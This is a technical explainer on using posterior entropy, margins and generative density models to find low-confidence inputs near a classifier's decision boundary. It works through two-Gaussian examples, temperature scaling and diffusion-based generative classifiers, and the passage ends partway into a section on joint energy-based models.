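# Using the posterior entropy of a generative model to find low-confidence examples that probe a classifier

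## What are a class posterior, its entropy and a density model?

A classifier is a trained model that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. One way to study a classifier is to examine the inputs for which those probabilities are most evenly divided. For example, *BAYES-TREX* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) searched for images that a handwritten-digit classifier scores as half 1 and half 7, and the images it found averaged 0.49 for each digit. Comparing thirty of these images can suggest what separates the two classes for this classifier. If most of them show an upright stroke with a stub of a bar at the top, the length of the bar is probably what matters, and the stub marks roughly where the label changes. If some of them look like ordinary 7s, the classifier's border between 1 and 7 is not where a human reader would put it. Such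 mismatches do occur; Booth and colleagues note that a person could readily classify some of their ambiguous images.

Neither conclusion requires access to the weights of the probed classifier, which is the trained model under study. The classifier only has to return probabilities for each input image.

### The class posterior and its entropy

A classifier's class posterior, written p(y|x), is the probability it assigns to each class y given the input x. The prior, p(y), is the probability of a class before the input is known. A neural network usually computes the posterior in a final step, the softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, describe the softmax output as a "surrogate" confidence score. This caution is reasonable because the numbers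 can sum to one without matching how often the classifier is right. A classifier that gives higher probabilities than its accuracy warrants is overconfident.

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two most probable classes tie. The predicted class changes abruptly at the boundary, but the probabilities normally change gradually, so no class has a high probability for inputs near the boundary. An input is a low-confidence example if no class has a high probability for it.

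Posterior entropy puts a number on how evenly the probabilities are spread:

H(x) = −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x), summed over the classes y

The quantity −log p is large for an improbable class and zero for a certain one, so the entropy is the surprise one should expect, on average, on learning the class. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For two classes:

- (0.99, 0.01) gives 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.056 nats
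- (0.9, 0.1) gives 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats
- (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.693 nats

With two classes, entropy changes quickly near certainty and slowly near a tie. Lowering the larger probability from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the entropy almost sixfold, but (0.55, 0.45) still gives 0.688 nats, close to the 0.693 of an exact tie. Entropy is therefore good at separating confident predictions from doubtful ones but rather poor at telling an exact tie from a near tie. Its maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of classes, or 2.303 nats for ten digits.

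### Density models and Bayes' rule

The definitions so far allow a high-entropy image to be meaningless. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, contains 28 by 28 pixel images, so each image is a point in 784-dimensional space. Nearly all of that space is visual static, and a digit classifier returns probabilities for static just as it does for digits. Restricting the search to plausible images requires a model of what they look like.

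A density model estimates how likely each input is, p(x), or how likely it is within a class, p(x|y). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph, describes the usual way to train one, which is to adjust the parameters until the model's distribution is as close as possible to that of the data. If we measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this is equivalent to maximizing the average of log p(x) over the training examples, because the rest of the divergence does not depend on the model. The divergence also becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a region where real data occur, so training pushes the model to cover all of the data, including odd shapes. But a density must integrate to one over all possible images, and nobody can compute that integral for a flexible network in hundreds of dimensions. Much of the variety among generative models comes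 from different ways of avoiding this computation.

With a density for each class, Bayes' rule yields a class posterior. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) gives it in full:

p(yᵢ|x) = p(x|yᵢ) p(yᵢ) / Σⱼ p(x|yⱼ) p(yⱼ)

Suppose an image can only be a 1 or a 7, and is three times as likely among 1s as among 7s. If 1s and 7s are equally common, the posterior is (0.75, 0.25) and the entropy is 0.562 nats. If 7s are three times as common as 1s, the same image has a posterior of (0.5, 0.5) and an entropy of 0.693 nats. Many applications assume equal priors, so the predicted class is the one with the highest p(x|y).

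Bayes' rule divides by p(x), the density of the image over all classes, so making the image a million times less likely under every class would not change the posterior. Posterior entropy alone therefore cannot distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. An ambiguous input fits more than one class, so more data would not settle its label, while an unfamiliar input is unlike the training data. The density p(x) can help distinguish them, which is a large part of the reason for using a density model.

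### Three families of generator

People who probe classifiers often need samples more than density values. They can get samples from a generator, a learned function or process that turns random numbers into realistic inputs. The random numbers behind each input form its code, and the generator's latent space is the space of these codes.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks. The encoder maps an image to a small region of latent space, and the decoder maps a code, which is a point in that space, back to an image. Training balances accurate reconstruction against keeping the codes close to a standard normal distribution. To generate an image, one draws a code from that normal distribution and decodes it. Booth and colleagues used codes of only five numbers for digits. VAE images tend to be blurry because, under the usual squared-error training, the best output for a code is the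 average of all the images that could have led to it. Where 1s and 7s overlap in latent space, the decoder returns a blend of both. The half-1, half-7 digits came from a VAE, so some of their ambiguity may come from the generator rather than from real handwriting.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. Sampling an image takes a single step, which is to draw a code and run the generator on it. The images are usually sharper than a VAE's. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images depart from real ones, Booth and colleagues report 11.8 for their digit GAN and 72.3 for their VAE (lower is better). However, a GAN defines only a sampling procedure and no explicit density, whereas for a VAE or a diffusion model one can at least bound or approximate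 p(x). GAN training can also end in mode collapse, where the generator produces only a narrow range of images, which makes rare ones harder to find.

Diffusion models use a fixed procedure that gradually adds Gaussian noise to an image until only noise remains. A network learns to reverse this procedure one step at a time. Sampling starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, so it takes many passes where a GAN takes one. The user can also intervene at each step, and guidance means steering the steps with the gradient of a chosen score. Many diffusion models also accept a class label or text prompt that sets the kind of image they produce.

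Which family is good enough depends on the images. In December 2024 Maryam and colleagues compared all three on five classification tasks, with 364 human assessors. VAEs and GANs did well on digits, but on more complex collections of photographs diffusion models generated up to 80% more images that were valid and still showed the intended class. However, *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) used a GAN to make MNIST digits near a classifier's decision boundary, and human reviewers accepted only 11 of 25. Pulling the latent codes part of the way toward the average code, which makes images more typical and less varied, raised the figure to 20 of 25.

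### Two roles for the generative model

This kind of study can use a generative model in two places, but the phrase "posterior entropy of a generative model" strictly applies to only one of them.

A generative classifier obtains the class posterior by learning p(x|y) for every class and applying Bayes' rule. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trace the idea back at least to Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936 and say that the weak generative models of earlier decades held it back. Their own image classifier is a diffusion model. They add noise to the image, have the network predict that noise under each class label, repeat this with fresh noise and average the errors for each label. The label with the smallest average error becomes the prediction, since a small error is a proxy for a high log p(x|y). *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical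 Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same procedure to medical images. The procedure is slow because the computation grows in proportion to the number of classes. Choosing the best class requires only the order of the errors, but an entropy depends on their sizes, which reflect a reweighted bound on the log-likelihood rather than the log-likelihood itself.

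A generative classifier can behave quite differently from an ordinary one trained on the same data. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird pictures in which the background is a misleading clue to the label, Li and colleagues measured 79.4% accuracy on the hardest group of images, against 32.2% for a conventionally trained network. The entropy of a generative classifier's posterior therefore describes that model's uncertainty, and may not be a good guide to another classifier's.

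Alternatively, the generative model can leave the classifying alone and keep the examples realistic, while the probed classifier supplies the posterior. This is the arrangement in Booth and colleagues. They write f(x) for the probabilities that the classifier returns, fix a target **p** such as half 1 and half 7, and sample images from

p(x | f(x) = **p**) ∝ p(x) · p(f(x) = **p** | x)

The density model provides the first factor on the right and the classifier the second. All the inputs for which the classifier returns the chosen probabilities form a level set, and the factor p(x) favors the members of that set that could plausibly turn up in the data. Their illustration is a classifier that separates corgis from loaves of bread. One can push an arbitrary image to a half-and-half score by altering its pixels, but the result is something nobody would ever photograph, and it says little about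 how the classifier normally behaves. With the digits the weighting seems to have worked: in a map of the latent space, the half-1, half-7 samples lie between the two classes and close to ordinary samples. (The left side of the formula is also a "posterior" in the Bayesian sense, but one over images. The class posterior is f(x).)

Software testers divide the task in much the same way. Merabishvili and colleagues use "boundary testing" to mean a search through regions where the class confidences are similar, with a generator to keep the test images believable. A tester also needs to know the right answer for each image. Maryam and colleagues show three generated digits that a classifier got "wrong". Only one counts against the classifier, a digit that is still a clear 9, as intended. Another is a good digit that has turned into a different one, and the last is not a digit at all.

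### Why not use the test set, or a heat map?

The test set is the easiest place to look for low-confidence examples, but it may contain very few. Booth and colleagues found only 12 two-way ties or near-ties among 10,000 MNIST test images. Odd test examples also don't always reveal something about the classifier. Of 84 test digits that their classifier got wrong with a confidence of 85% or more, 60 were mislabeled. Maryam and colleagues also point out that training and test sets may not cover the conditions in which a classifier is deployed.

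Explaining a classifier by showing examples also differs from the more familiar approach of explaining it by input features. A feature-based method marks the parts of one input that contributed most to the prediction, for instance with a saliency map, a heat map laid over the pixels. Saliency maps are popular, but *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) notes that researchers have repeatedly questioned how far to trust them. An example-based method shows whole inputs, and the viewer must work out what they have in common. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, sort the examples into six kinds, several of which depend on a query, the input whose prediction someone wants explained.

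| Kind | What it is | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Similar example | A training example closest to the query | Near the query, though not always on its side of the boundary |
| Counterfactual | The closest example with a different predicted class | Across the boundary from the query |
| Semi-factual | The farthest example with the same predicted class | On the query's side, toward the boundary |
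| Influential instance | A training example with a large effect on the trained model | Where it bends the boundary |
| Prototype | A typical member of a class | In a dense region of the data |
| Concept | A part that many examples share, such as a leaf in pictures of trees | No fixed position |

A low-confidence example is most like a counterfactual, but it needs no query and sits at the boundary itself. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites work from 2004 in which examples near class boundaries were often more instructive than the ones nearest to the query.

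Examples do not show which of their features matter to the classifier, so a viewer may think color matters when the classifier depends on shape. In *Alike Parts*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) criticize prototypes for this and propose highlighting the important features that an input shares with its nearest prototype. Saliency maps can similarly highlight important features in generated examples. Booth and colleagues generated a scene of cubes and cylinders in which a classifier reported one sphere with 97.1% confidence. A saliency map highlighted a small red cylinder, and when they removed the cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1%.

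Poché and colleagues exclude generated examples from their survey. They argue that generators often fail to produce plausible images of complex data, and that people more readily accept an explanation that does not use one model to explain another. But showing real examples can expose private records from the training data, according to *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

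## When does high entropy mean that an input is near the decision boundary?

With two classes, high posterior entropy always means that the two probabilities are close to equal. With three or more, it can also mean that one class is much more probable than any other and the rest share the remaining probability. In either case, entropy alone does not indicate how far the input is from the decision boundary, or whether similar inputs occur in real data. A model with a single input variable can show most of this, since everything in it can be calculated exactly.

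### Two overlapping classes

Let each input be a single number, x, and let there be two equally common classes, A and B. Inputs in class A follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean −m and variance 1, and inputs in class B follow one with mean +m and variance 1. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, derives the class posterior for this model. Because the classes are equally common, the priors cancel in Bayes' rule. The log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, are then just the difference between the two log-densities:

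log [p(B|x) / p(A|x)] = (x + m)²/2 − (x − m)²/2 = 2mx

The x² terms cancel because the variances are equal, which leaves a straight line through zero. The probability of B is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−2mx)), and the decision boundary is the single point x = 0. If z = 2m|x| is the size of the log-odds, substituting these probabilities into the definition of entropy gives

H(x) = log(1 + e^(−z)) + z/(1 + e^z)

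This is log 2 at the boundary and falls steadily as z grows. For m = 1:

| x | Log-odds | Probability of B | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

At x = 1, the center of class B, the entropy is still more than half its maximum. When classes overlap this much, even typical inputs have an uncertain class. We assume for now that the probed classifier has learned this posterior exactly, although a real classifier's probabilities may not match those of any generative model.

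### Why boundary cases are rare

The top probability is below 0.9 when the odds are less than 9 to 1, so when 2m|x| is less than log 9, or about 2.2. The share of inputs in that band depends heavily on m:

| m | Accuracy | Band where the top probability is below 0.9 | Inputs in the band | Inputs with both probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | −1.10 to 1.10 | 52% | 4.9% |
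| 2 | 97.7% | −0.55 to 0.55 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | −0.37 to 0.37 | 0.4% | 0.03% |

Raising m from 1 to 3 makes the band a third as wide, but most of the drop occurs because inputs become rarer between the classes, with the density at x = 0 falling by a factor of 55. At m = 3, collecting 100 inputs with a top probability below 0.9 would take about 26,000 random draws, and collecting 100 near-ties would take about 340,000. Near-ties are not much more common among real digits. Booth and colleagues found 12 ties and near-ties among 10,000 test images. The better the classes separate, the less random sampling helps, so one has to search for boundary cases deliberately. In simulations, Leznik drew the inputs evenly between −3 and 3 because the Gaussian mixture would have put too few of them near zero.

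A rule such as "keep the most uncertain tenth" does not avoid this problem. *Generative Learning of Separatrices* (Crabtree, Georgiou and colleagues, 2026) uses that rule to locate the boundaries between starting points from which a physical or mathematical system ends up in different states. One of its examples scores 160,000 points on an even grid and keeps the 16,000 with the highest entropy. An even grid puts plenty of points near the boundaries, but a sample from the two Gaussians may not. With m = 1, every input in the most uncertain tenth of such a sample would have a top probability of about 0.60 or less. With m = 3, that tenth would include inputs with a top probability of 0.99997. These inputs would be kept even though their class is almost certain, so it helps to check the entropy values as well as the ranking.

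### Entropy, least confidence and margin

Least confidence and margin are other ways to score uncertainty besides entropy. The least-confidence score is one minus the top probability. The margin is the gap between the top two probabilities, and a small margin means high uncertainty.

With two classes, least confidence, margin and entropy all rank inputs in the same order of uncertainty. If the top probability is p, the least-confidence score is 1 − p, the margin is 2p − 1, and the entropy depends only on p and falls as p rises from 0.5 to 1.

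With three classes they can produce three different orders:

| Posterior | Entropy (nats) | Least confidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.09 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

An input with the posterior (0.5, 0.5, 0) lies exactly on a decision boundary, yet it has the lowest entropy of the three. Entropy rises when probability spreads over more classes, whether or not any of them is nearly as probable as the top class. The problem gets worse as the number of classes grows. If a digit classifier gives 0.86 to one digit and divides the remaining 0.14 evenly among the other nine, the entropy is 0.71 nats, higher than for an exact two-way tie. Ranking images by entropy would therefore place that fairly confident prediction above an image whose posterior is split evenly between 1 and 7.

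Of the three scores, only the margin is zero everywhere on the boundary and nowhere else. *Learning Interpretable Models Using Uncertainty Oracles* (2019) illustrates this with maps of the scores for a linear classifier, where only the margin-based score came close to its maximum along the boundaries between two labels. Its method uses the margin for this and related reasons. For studying the border between two particular classes, the margin, or a target such as half 1 and half 7, seems to me a more natural choice than entropy. Entropy makes more sense for finding inputs where the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. Very high entropy does mean that no class is clearly ahead, because entropy reaches its maximum only when all classes are equally probable.

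### What temperature scaling changes

Entropy also depends on how sharp the classifier's probabilities are, which people often adjust after training. The standard method is temperature scaling, which divides the logits (the raw scores that go into the softmax) by a constant T. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* as a remedy for overconfidence, and chose the T that best fit the labels of a held-out validation set. A T above 1 raises the entropy of every prediction that is not already an even split, and a T below 1 lowers it, but neither changes which class has the largest logit. For one 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3%.

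In the two-Gaussian example, temperature scaling turns the log-odds 2mx into 2mx/T. One of the classifiers in Leznik's simulations has log-odds three times too large, which T = 3 would correct exactly. Before the correction, with m = 1, this classifier gives class B a probability of 0.95 at x = 0.5 instead of 0.73, and the entropy is 0.19 nats instead of 0.58. The top probability is below 0.9 for 18% of inputs, compared with 52% for the exact posterior. But the boundary is still at x = 0, and ranking the inputs by entropy gives the same order. With two classes, then, changing the temperature can change which inputs pass a cutoff such as "entropy above 0.5", but not which inputs are the hundred most uncertain.

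This breaks down with three or more classes. Dividing the logits by T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. With T = 0.5 the probabilities are squared, and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) becomes roughly (0.82, 0.09, 0.09). Its entropy drops from 0.95 to 0.60 nats, while (0.5, 0.5, 0) stays at 0.69. The two inputs have changed places, and the one on the boundary now ranks as more uncertain. With T = 2 the gap widens instead, to 1.06 against 0.69. Correcting an overconfident classifier calls for a T above 1, so the correction that makes the probabilities more believable can also make entropy a worse guide to two-way boundaries. (The exact zero exaggerates this a little, because a small third probability would also grow.)

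Changing the temperature can also change how inputs rank by top probability. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give two three-class inputs whose top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) has a four-class example in which the ranking of three images is different at each of three temperatures.

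It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare, because two inputs trade places only at isolated temperatures and only if their logits are finely tuned. I don't find the point about isolated temperatures convincing, since two inputs that trade places at T = 2 can stay swapped at every higher temperature. Their experiments are better evidence. On photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed how well the confidence ranking separated right predictions from wrong ones. However, this result covers the whole ranking, and someone probing a classifier may look only at the few dozen most uncertain inputs.

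### Closeness in probability and distance in input space

So far, "near the boundary" has meant that the top two probabilities are close. It can also mean that a small change to the input would change the predicted class. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the two, defining one quantity as a gap between logits (outputs of the network) and another as the distance from the input to the boundary in input space.

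In the two-Gaussian example, the distance to the boundary is |x| and the logit gap is 2m|x|, so the ratio between them depends on m. An input with a top probability of 0.9 is 1.10 units from the boundary when m = 1 and 0.37 units away when m = 3. Within either model, inputs with lower entropy are farther from the boundary, but two inputs with the same entropy can be at different distances if they come from different models.

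Probabilities also become hard to tell apart far from the boundary. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) points out that they saturate quickly, so easy and very easy inputs look alike. With m = 3, doubling the distance from x = 1 to x = 2 raises the top probability only from 0.998 to 0.99999, while the log-odds double from 6 to 12. Someone without access to the logits can recover the difference between the top two from the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, if the classifier returns enough decimal places. Saturation matters little for ranking inputs near a tie, but it matters when a search has to start from a confident input and needs a signal to follow toward the boundary.

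A neural network's logits may change steeply around one image and gently around another, so two images with the same entropy can be at very different distances from the boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) tested how well the logit gap tracks this distance in networks trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs. The gap was a good stand-in for distance in many of them, but the correlation was weak in some. Because of their special training, this result is not a reason to assume that the logit gap tracks distance in an ordinary classifier. To find inputs that a small change would push into another class, it is safer to measure directly how large a change is needed.

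### Why entropy needs a density model

With one input variable, the boundary is a point between the classes, but with more variables it extends far beyond both classes. If we add a second variable, y, that follows the same standard Gaussian in both classes, it carries no information about the label. The log-odds are still 2mx, so the boundary is now the whole vertical line x = 0. The point (0, 0) lies midway between the class centers and (0, 10) lies far from nearly all the data, but both have an entropy of 0.69 nats. The density at (0, 10) is lower than at (0, 0) by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. *Goodness-of-fit testing of the distribution of posterior classification probabilities* (2025) gives the general formula for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. The log-odds are a weighted sum of the input variables plus a constant, so the boundary is a flat surface that extends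 without end.

A search that only maximizes entropy does not favor one part of this surface over another. If it starts at (2, 10) and follows the gradient of the entropy, it moves straight to (0, 10), because changing y does not change the entropy. On images, such a search can end at static. Crabtree and colleagues describe a related problem with trained networks, where high entropy may mean that a boundary is close or only that there were few training examples in the area. They add that a network may also be confidently wrong where it has to extrapolate, so unfamiliar inputs do not reliably produce uncertain predictions.

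Density alone is no better. In the one-variable example with m = 3, the density is 0.0044 both at x = 0, where the two classes tie, and at x = 5.76, on the far side of class B, where the classifier is practically certain. A strict density cutoff would also remove the low-confidence inputs being sought, since the density at the tie is 45 times lower than at the center of either class.

Both density and uncertainty are needed to choose the inputs. A simple way to combine them is to fix the uncertainty first, for example by requiring a margin below 0.1, and then use the density to choose among the inputs that qualify. Booth and colleagues' formula does this by weighting the members of a level set by p(x). Maximizing a weighted sum, log p(x) + λH(x), is harder because the λ it needs depends on the pair of classes. With m = 3, the log-density is 3.8 nats lower at the tie than at a class center,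 and the entropy is at most 0.69 nats higher, so the tie scores higher only if λ is above about 5.5. Sampling in proportion to density is also better than taking the single densest input. In the two-variable example, the densest point on the boundary is always (0, 0), whereas sampling returns points spread along the line, mostly with y between −2 and 2, and so shows which features can vary while the classifier's confidence stays low.

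## Should the entropy come from the generative model or from the classifier?

The entropy has to come from the probed classifier if the goal is to find inputs on which that classifier is unsure. The entropy of a generative classifier's posterior instead estimates how ambiguous an input is, given the data the generative model learned from. Comparing the two can suggest whether the probed classifier is unsure about the inputs that are ambiguous.

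In theory, the two entropies should agree. *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) treats generative classifiers and discriminative ones, which learn p(y|x) directly, as equivalent once the class frequencies are known. Two perfect models of the same data would therefore give the same entropy for any given input. That entropy would not always be zero, because even a classifier that matched the test distribution exactly would usually make some errors, as *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out. The paper adds that an exact match is unrealistic. When the two entropies differ, at least one model is wrong, but the difference alone does not show which.

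### The four combinations

| Generative model's entropy | Classifier's entropy | Usual reading | How a wrong density model could give the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The input is ambiguous, and the classifier's probabilities reflect that | The density model ignores the class, and the classifier is unsure for reasons of its own |
| High | Low | The classifier is overconfident | The density model blurs a detail that settles the class, and the classifier uses that detail |
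| Low | High | The classifier misses some evidence, or its boundary is in the wrong place | The density model is falsely certain about an ambiguous input |
| Low | Low | The input is clear | Both models learned the same misleading clue |

In the two-Gaussian example, a single fault can produce several of these combinations. With m = 3, the true boundary is at x = 0. A classifier that has learned the right slope but puts its boundary at x = 1 has an entropy of 0.02 nats at x = 0, where the true entropy is 0.69 nats, so it looks overconfident there. At x = 1 the two values are swapped. At x = 0.5 both entropies are 0.19 nats, but the true posterior favors class B with a probability of 0.95 and the classifier favors class A with the same probability. Entropy does not depend on which class is more probable, so it helps to compare the predicted classes as well.

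Changing the temperature of either model can change whether an input's entropy counts as "high", which moves the input to another row of the table, so both models need calibrating on labeled data first. If the density model does badly on that data, its entropy is of little use as a check on the classifier's. Labels from several people can provide a further check, because they do not depend on either model.

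### From denoising errors to probabilities

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, used a diffusion classifier's noise-prediction errors to compute a posterior. Let E(y) be the squared error under label y, averaged over noise levels and random draws of noise. With equally common classes,

p(y|x) = exp(−E(y)) / Σ exp(−E(y′)), summed over the classes y′

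The errors vary so much between draws that even thousands of draws per class would not separate the classes reliably. But the posterior depends only on the differences in error between classes, which vary much less if every class gets the same noise. The method therefore uses the same noise levels and draws for every class. *BiGain* (2026) writes the result as an average of paired differences. If these differences have a standard deviation of σ, their average over S independent draws has a standard error of σ/√S.

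Any remaining sampling error makes ambiguous images look clearer than they are. Suppose two classes are exactly tied, but the estimated log-odds have a standard error of 2. Some estimates will favor one class and some the other, and the entropy computed from them will average 0.46 nats instead of 0.69.

More draws take more time, so Li and colleagues tried each label 25 times on photographs of pets, then tried only the five labels with the lowest error another 225 times. One photograph took 18 seconds. With 1,000 possible labels, an image from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, took about 1,000 seconds. This shortcut works better for choosing a class than for computing an entropy, because it gives only rough probabilities for the discarded classes.

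A harder problem is the scale of E. A proper bound on the log-likelihood adds up the errors over all noise levels, with a separate weight for each level. The 2023 method averages the errors without these weights, because departing from the weights used in training lowered accuracy. Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, also note that diffusion models classify worse with the proper bound. The best score for picking a class is therefore not the one closest to a log-likelihood.

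Summing the errors over pixels can give a very different entropy from averaging them. If the summed errors of two classes differ by 10, the entropy is 0.0005 nats. Averaging the same errors over 1,000 pixel values reduces the difference to 0.01 and raises the entropy to 0.693 nats, close to the maximum, although the predicted class stays the same. It is safest to treat the temperature of these probabilities as unknown and fit it on labeled images.

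*Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* computes entropy from the shares of votes for each label, so the scale of the errors doesn't matter. Each draw of noise votes for the label with the lowest error. With the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on medical images, discarding the most uncertain 45% of cases raised accuracy from 94.8% to 100% on skin lesions and from 85.0% to 95% on chest X-rays, so vote entropy was good at finding likely misclassifications. But the vote shares are not a Bayesian posterior. If the low noise levels vote for one label and the high ones for another, the entropy will be high whether or not the image fits both classes.

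### How accurate and well calibrated are generative classifiers?

On ImageNet, the diffusion classifier of 2023 reached 79.1% accuracy. In March 2026, Sudakov and colleagues used an autoregressive model, which divides an image into pieces and predicts each piece from the earlier ones. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the image's likelihood under a class in one pass through the network. They averaged the log-likelihoods over 20 random orders of the pieces and reached 81.3%, compared with 77.2% for a diffusion classifier of similar size and 82.7% for DINOv2, a strong discriminative model. Their method was also up to 25 times faster than diffusion. Here too, a more direct estimate of the log-likelihood was less accurate, at 76.0%.

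Results on other data are more mixed. The medical diffusion classifiers came close to the best discriminative model on skin lesions (94.8% against 95.9%) but not on chest X-rays (86.1% against 91.6%). Without fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion scored 39.7% and 48.8% on these tasks, worse than guessing, since each has two equally common classes. A generator that makes attractive pictures may therefore be useless for judging ambiguity in a specialized field. In the 2025 study by Li and colleagues, a generative classifier was 79.8% accurate on online comments and a standard discriminative one was 90.6% accurate, although the generative classifier did better on the hardest group of comments.

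There is less evidence on calibration, and most of it comes from text. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) compared classifiers on a sentiment benchmark with five classes. A discriminative encoder was well calibrated at every training set size, while a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words, matched it only with plenty of data. The diffusion classifier returned only yes-or-no outputs, so its calibration could not be measured. Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and sometimes worse.

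*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (August 2026) reported typical calibration errors of 0.4 to 0.7 for the raw scores of a diffusion language model. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so the confidence of an ordinary prediction might be off by 50 percentage points. The researchers had to add an automatic calibration step. An image classifier need not be this poorly calibrated, but these results show that a model can rank classes well enough to be useful even when its probabilities are too inaccurate to use.

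### Most of the likelihood has nothing to do with the class

To model p(x|y), a network has to account for everything in the image, including background, lighting and texture. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen et al., 2019) explains why such a model can classify poorly. Knowing the label can reduce the average loss by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, or 2.3 nats for ten classes. The paper's basic model of CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, needed 3.47 bits for each of 3,072 color values, or about 7,400 nats per image. The label therefore accounts for at most about 0.03% of the training loss, so a model can ignore it and still do almost as well in training.

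That basic model classified only 56.8% of the photographs correctly. Giving the classification error more weight in training raised accuracy to 83.2%, but the model described the images slightly less well, at 3.54 bits per value. On handwritten digits, the basic model already had 96.9% accuracy. Knowing a digit's class makes most of its pixels easy to predict, whereas knowing that a photograph shows a cat does not reveal where the cat is or how it is sitting.

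The same imbalance can make the posterior far too certain when the model classifies. Bayes' rule uses only the difference between two log-likelihoods, but each is a sum over thousands of values. If the model is wrong by 0.01 nats per value, always in favor of the same class, the errors add up to 31 nats. A gap of 10 nats is enough to give a posterior of (0.99995, 0.00005) and an entropy of 0.0005 nats, so nearly every image can look unambiguous.

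Counting the same evidence repeatedly has this effect too. In the two-Gaussian example with m = 1, an input at x = 0.5 has log-odds of 1 and an entropy of 0.58 nats. If the data contain ten copies of this measurement and the density model treats them as independent, the log-odds become 10 and the entropy falls to 0.0005 nats, although the copies add no information. Neighboring pixels resemble one another, and a model that only partly captures the resemblance will overcount in the same way.

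Temperature scaling can correct for ten copies, because T = 10 restores the original log-odds, but it can't correct errors that differ from image to image. If one background adds 20 nats in favor of "cat" and another adds 20 in favor of "dog", dividing by T shrinks the evidence from the backgrounds and the animals by the same factor, so the entropy ranking still depends mostly on the backgrounds. Fine detail can also make the likelihood unstable. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* describes two images that look almost identical, but the model's encoder gave them different codes in 69% of positions, and their likelihoods differed noticeably.

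In 2019 Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images from different classes, pixel by pixel, to test a flow, a reversible network whose density can be computed exactly. On digits, the density fell as it should when the blends moved away from the real images, and every blend passed as real in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend passed in all 1,179 pairs, and the blends had a slightly higher average density than the real photographs. The model also classified some of these ambiguous blends with high confidence. A density model like this neither filters out unrealistic inputs nor reliably flags ambiguous ones.

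To test whether class-unrelated detail was to blame, they put the digits on backgrounds from CIFAR-10. The digits were as recognizable as before, and the model still classified 98% of them correctly. But the blends now had the same unrealistically high densities as the blended photographs. This is good evidence that the detail was to blame, because the experiment changed the background but not the classification task.

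Generative classifiers have improved a great deal since then, and a model that ignored the label could not reach 81.3% accuracy on 1,000 classes. Some newer methods also try to reduce the influence of the background. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes one that gives more weight to denoising errors on the main object, where they are more informative about the class. But higher accuracy does not rule out saturation, because a model can classify most images correctly and still have gaps of 50 nats on the ambiguous ones. It therefore makes sense to check the gaps before relying on the entropy.

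### Joint energy-based models

A joint energy-based model gets the posterior and the density from one network. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, started from an ordinary classifier, with a logit f(x, y) for each class, and read each logit as the log of a joint density, up to a constant:

log p(x, y) = f(x, y) − log Z

log p(x) = log Σ exp f(x, y) − log Z, summed over the classes y

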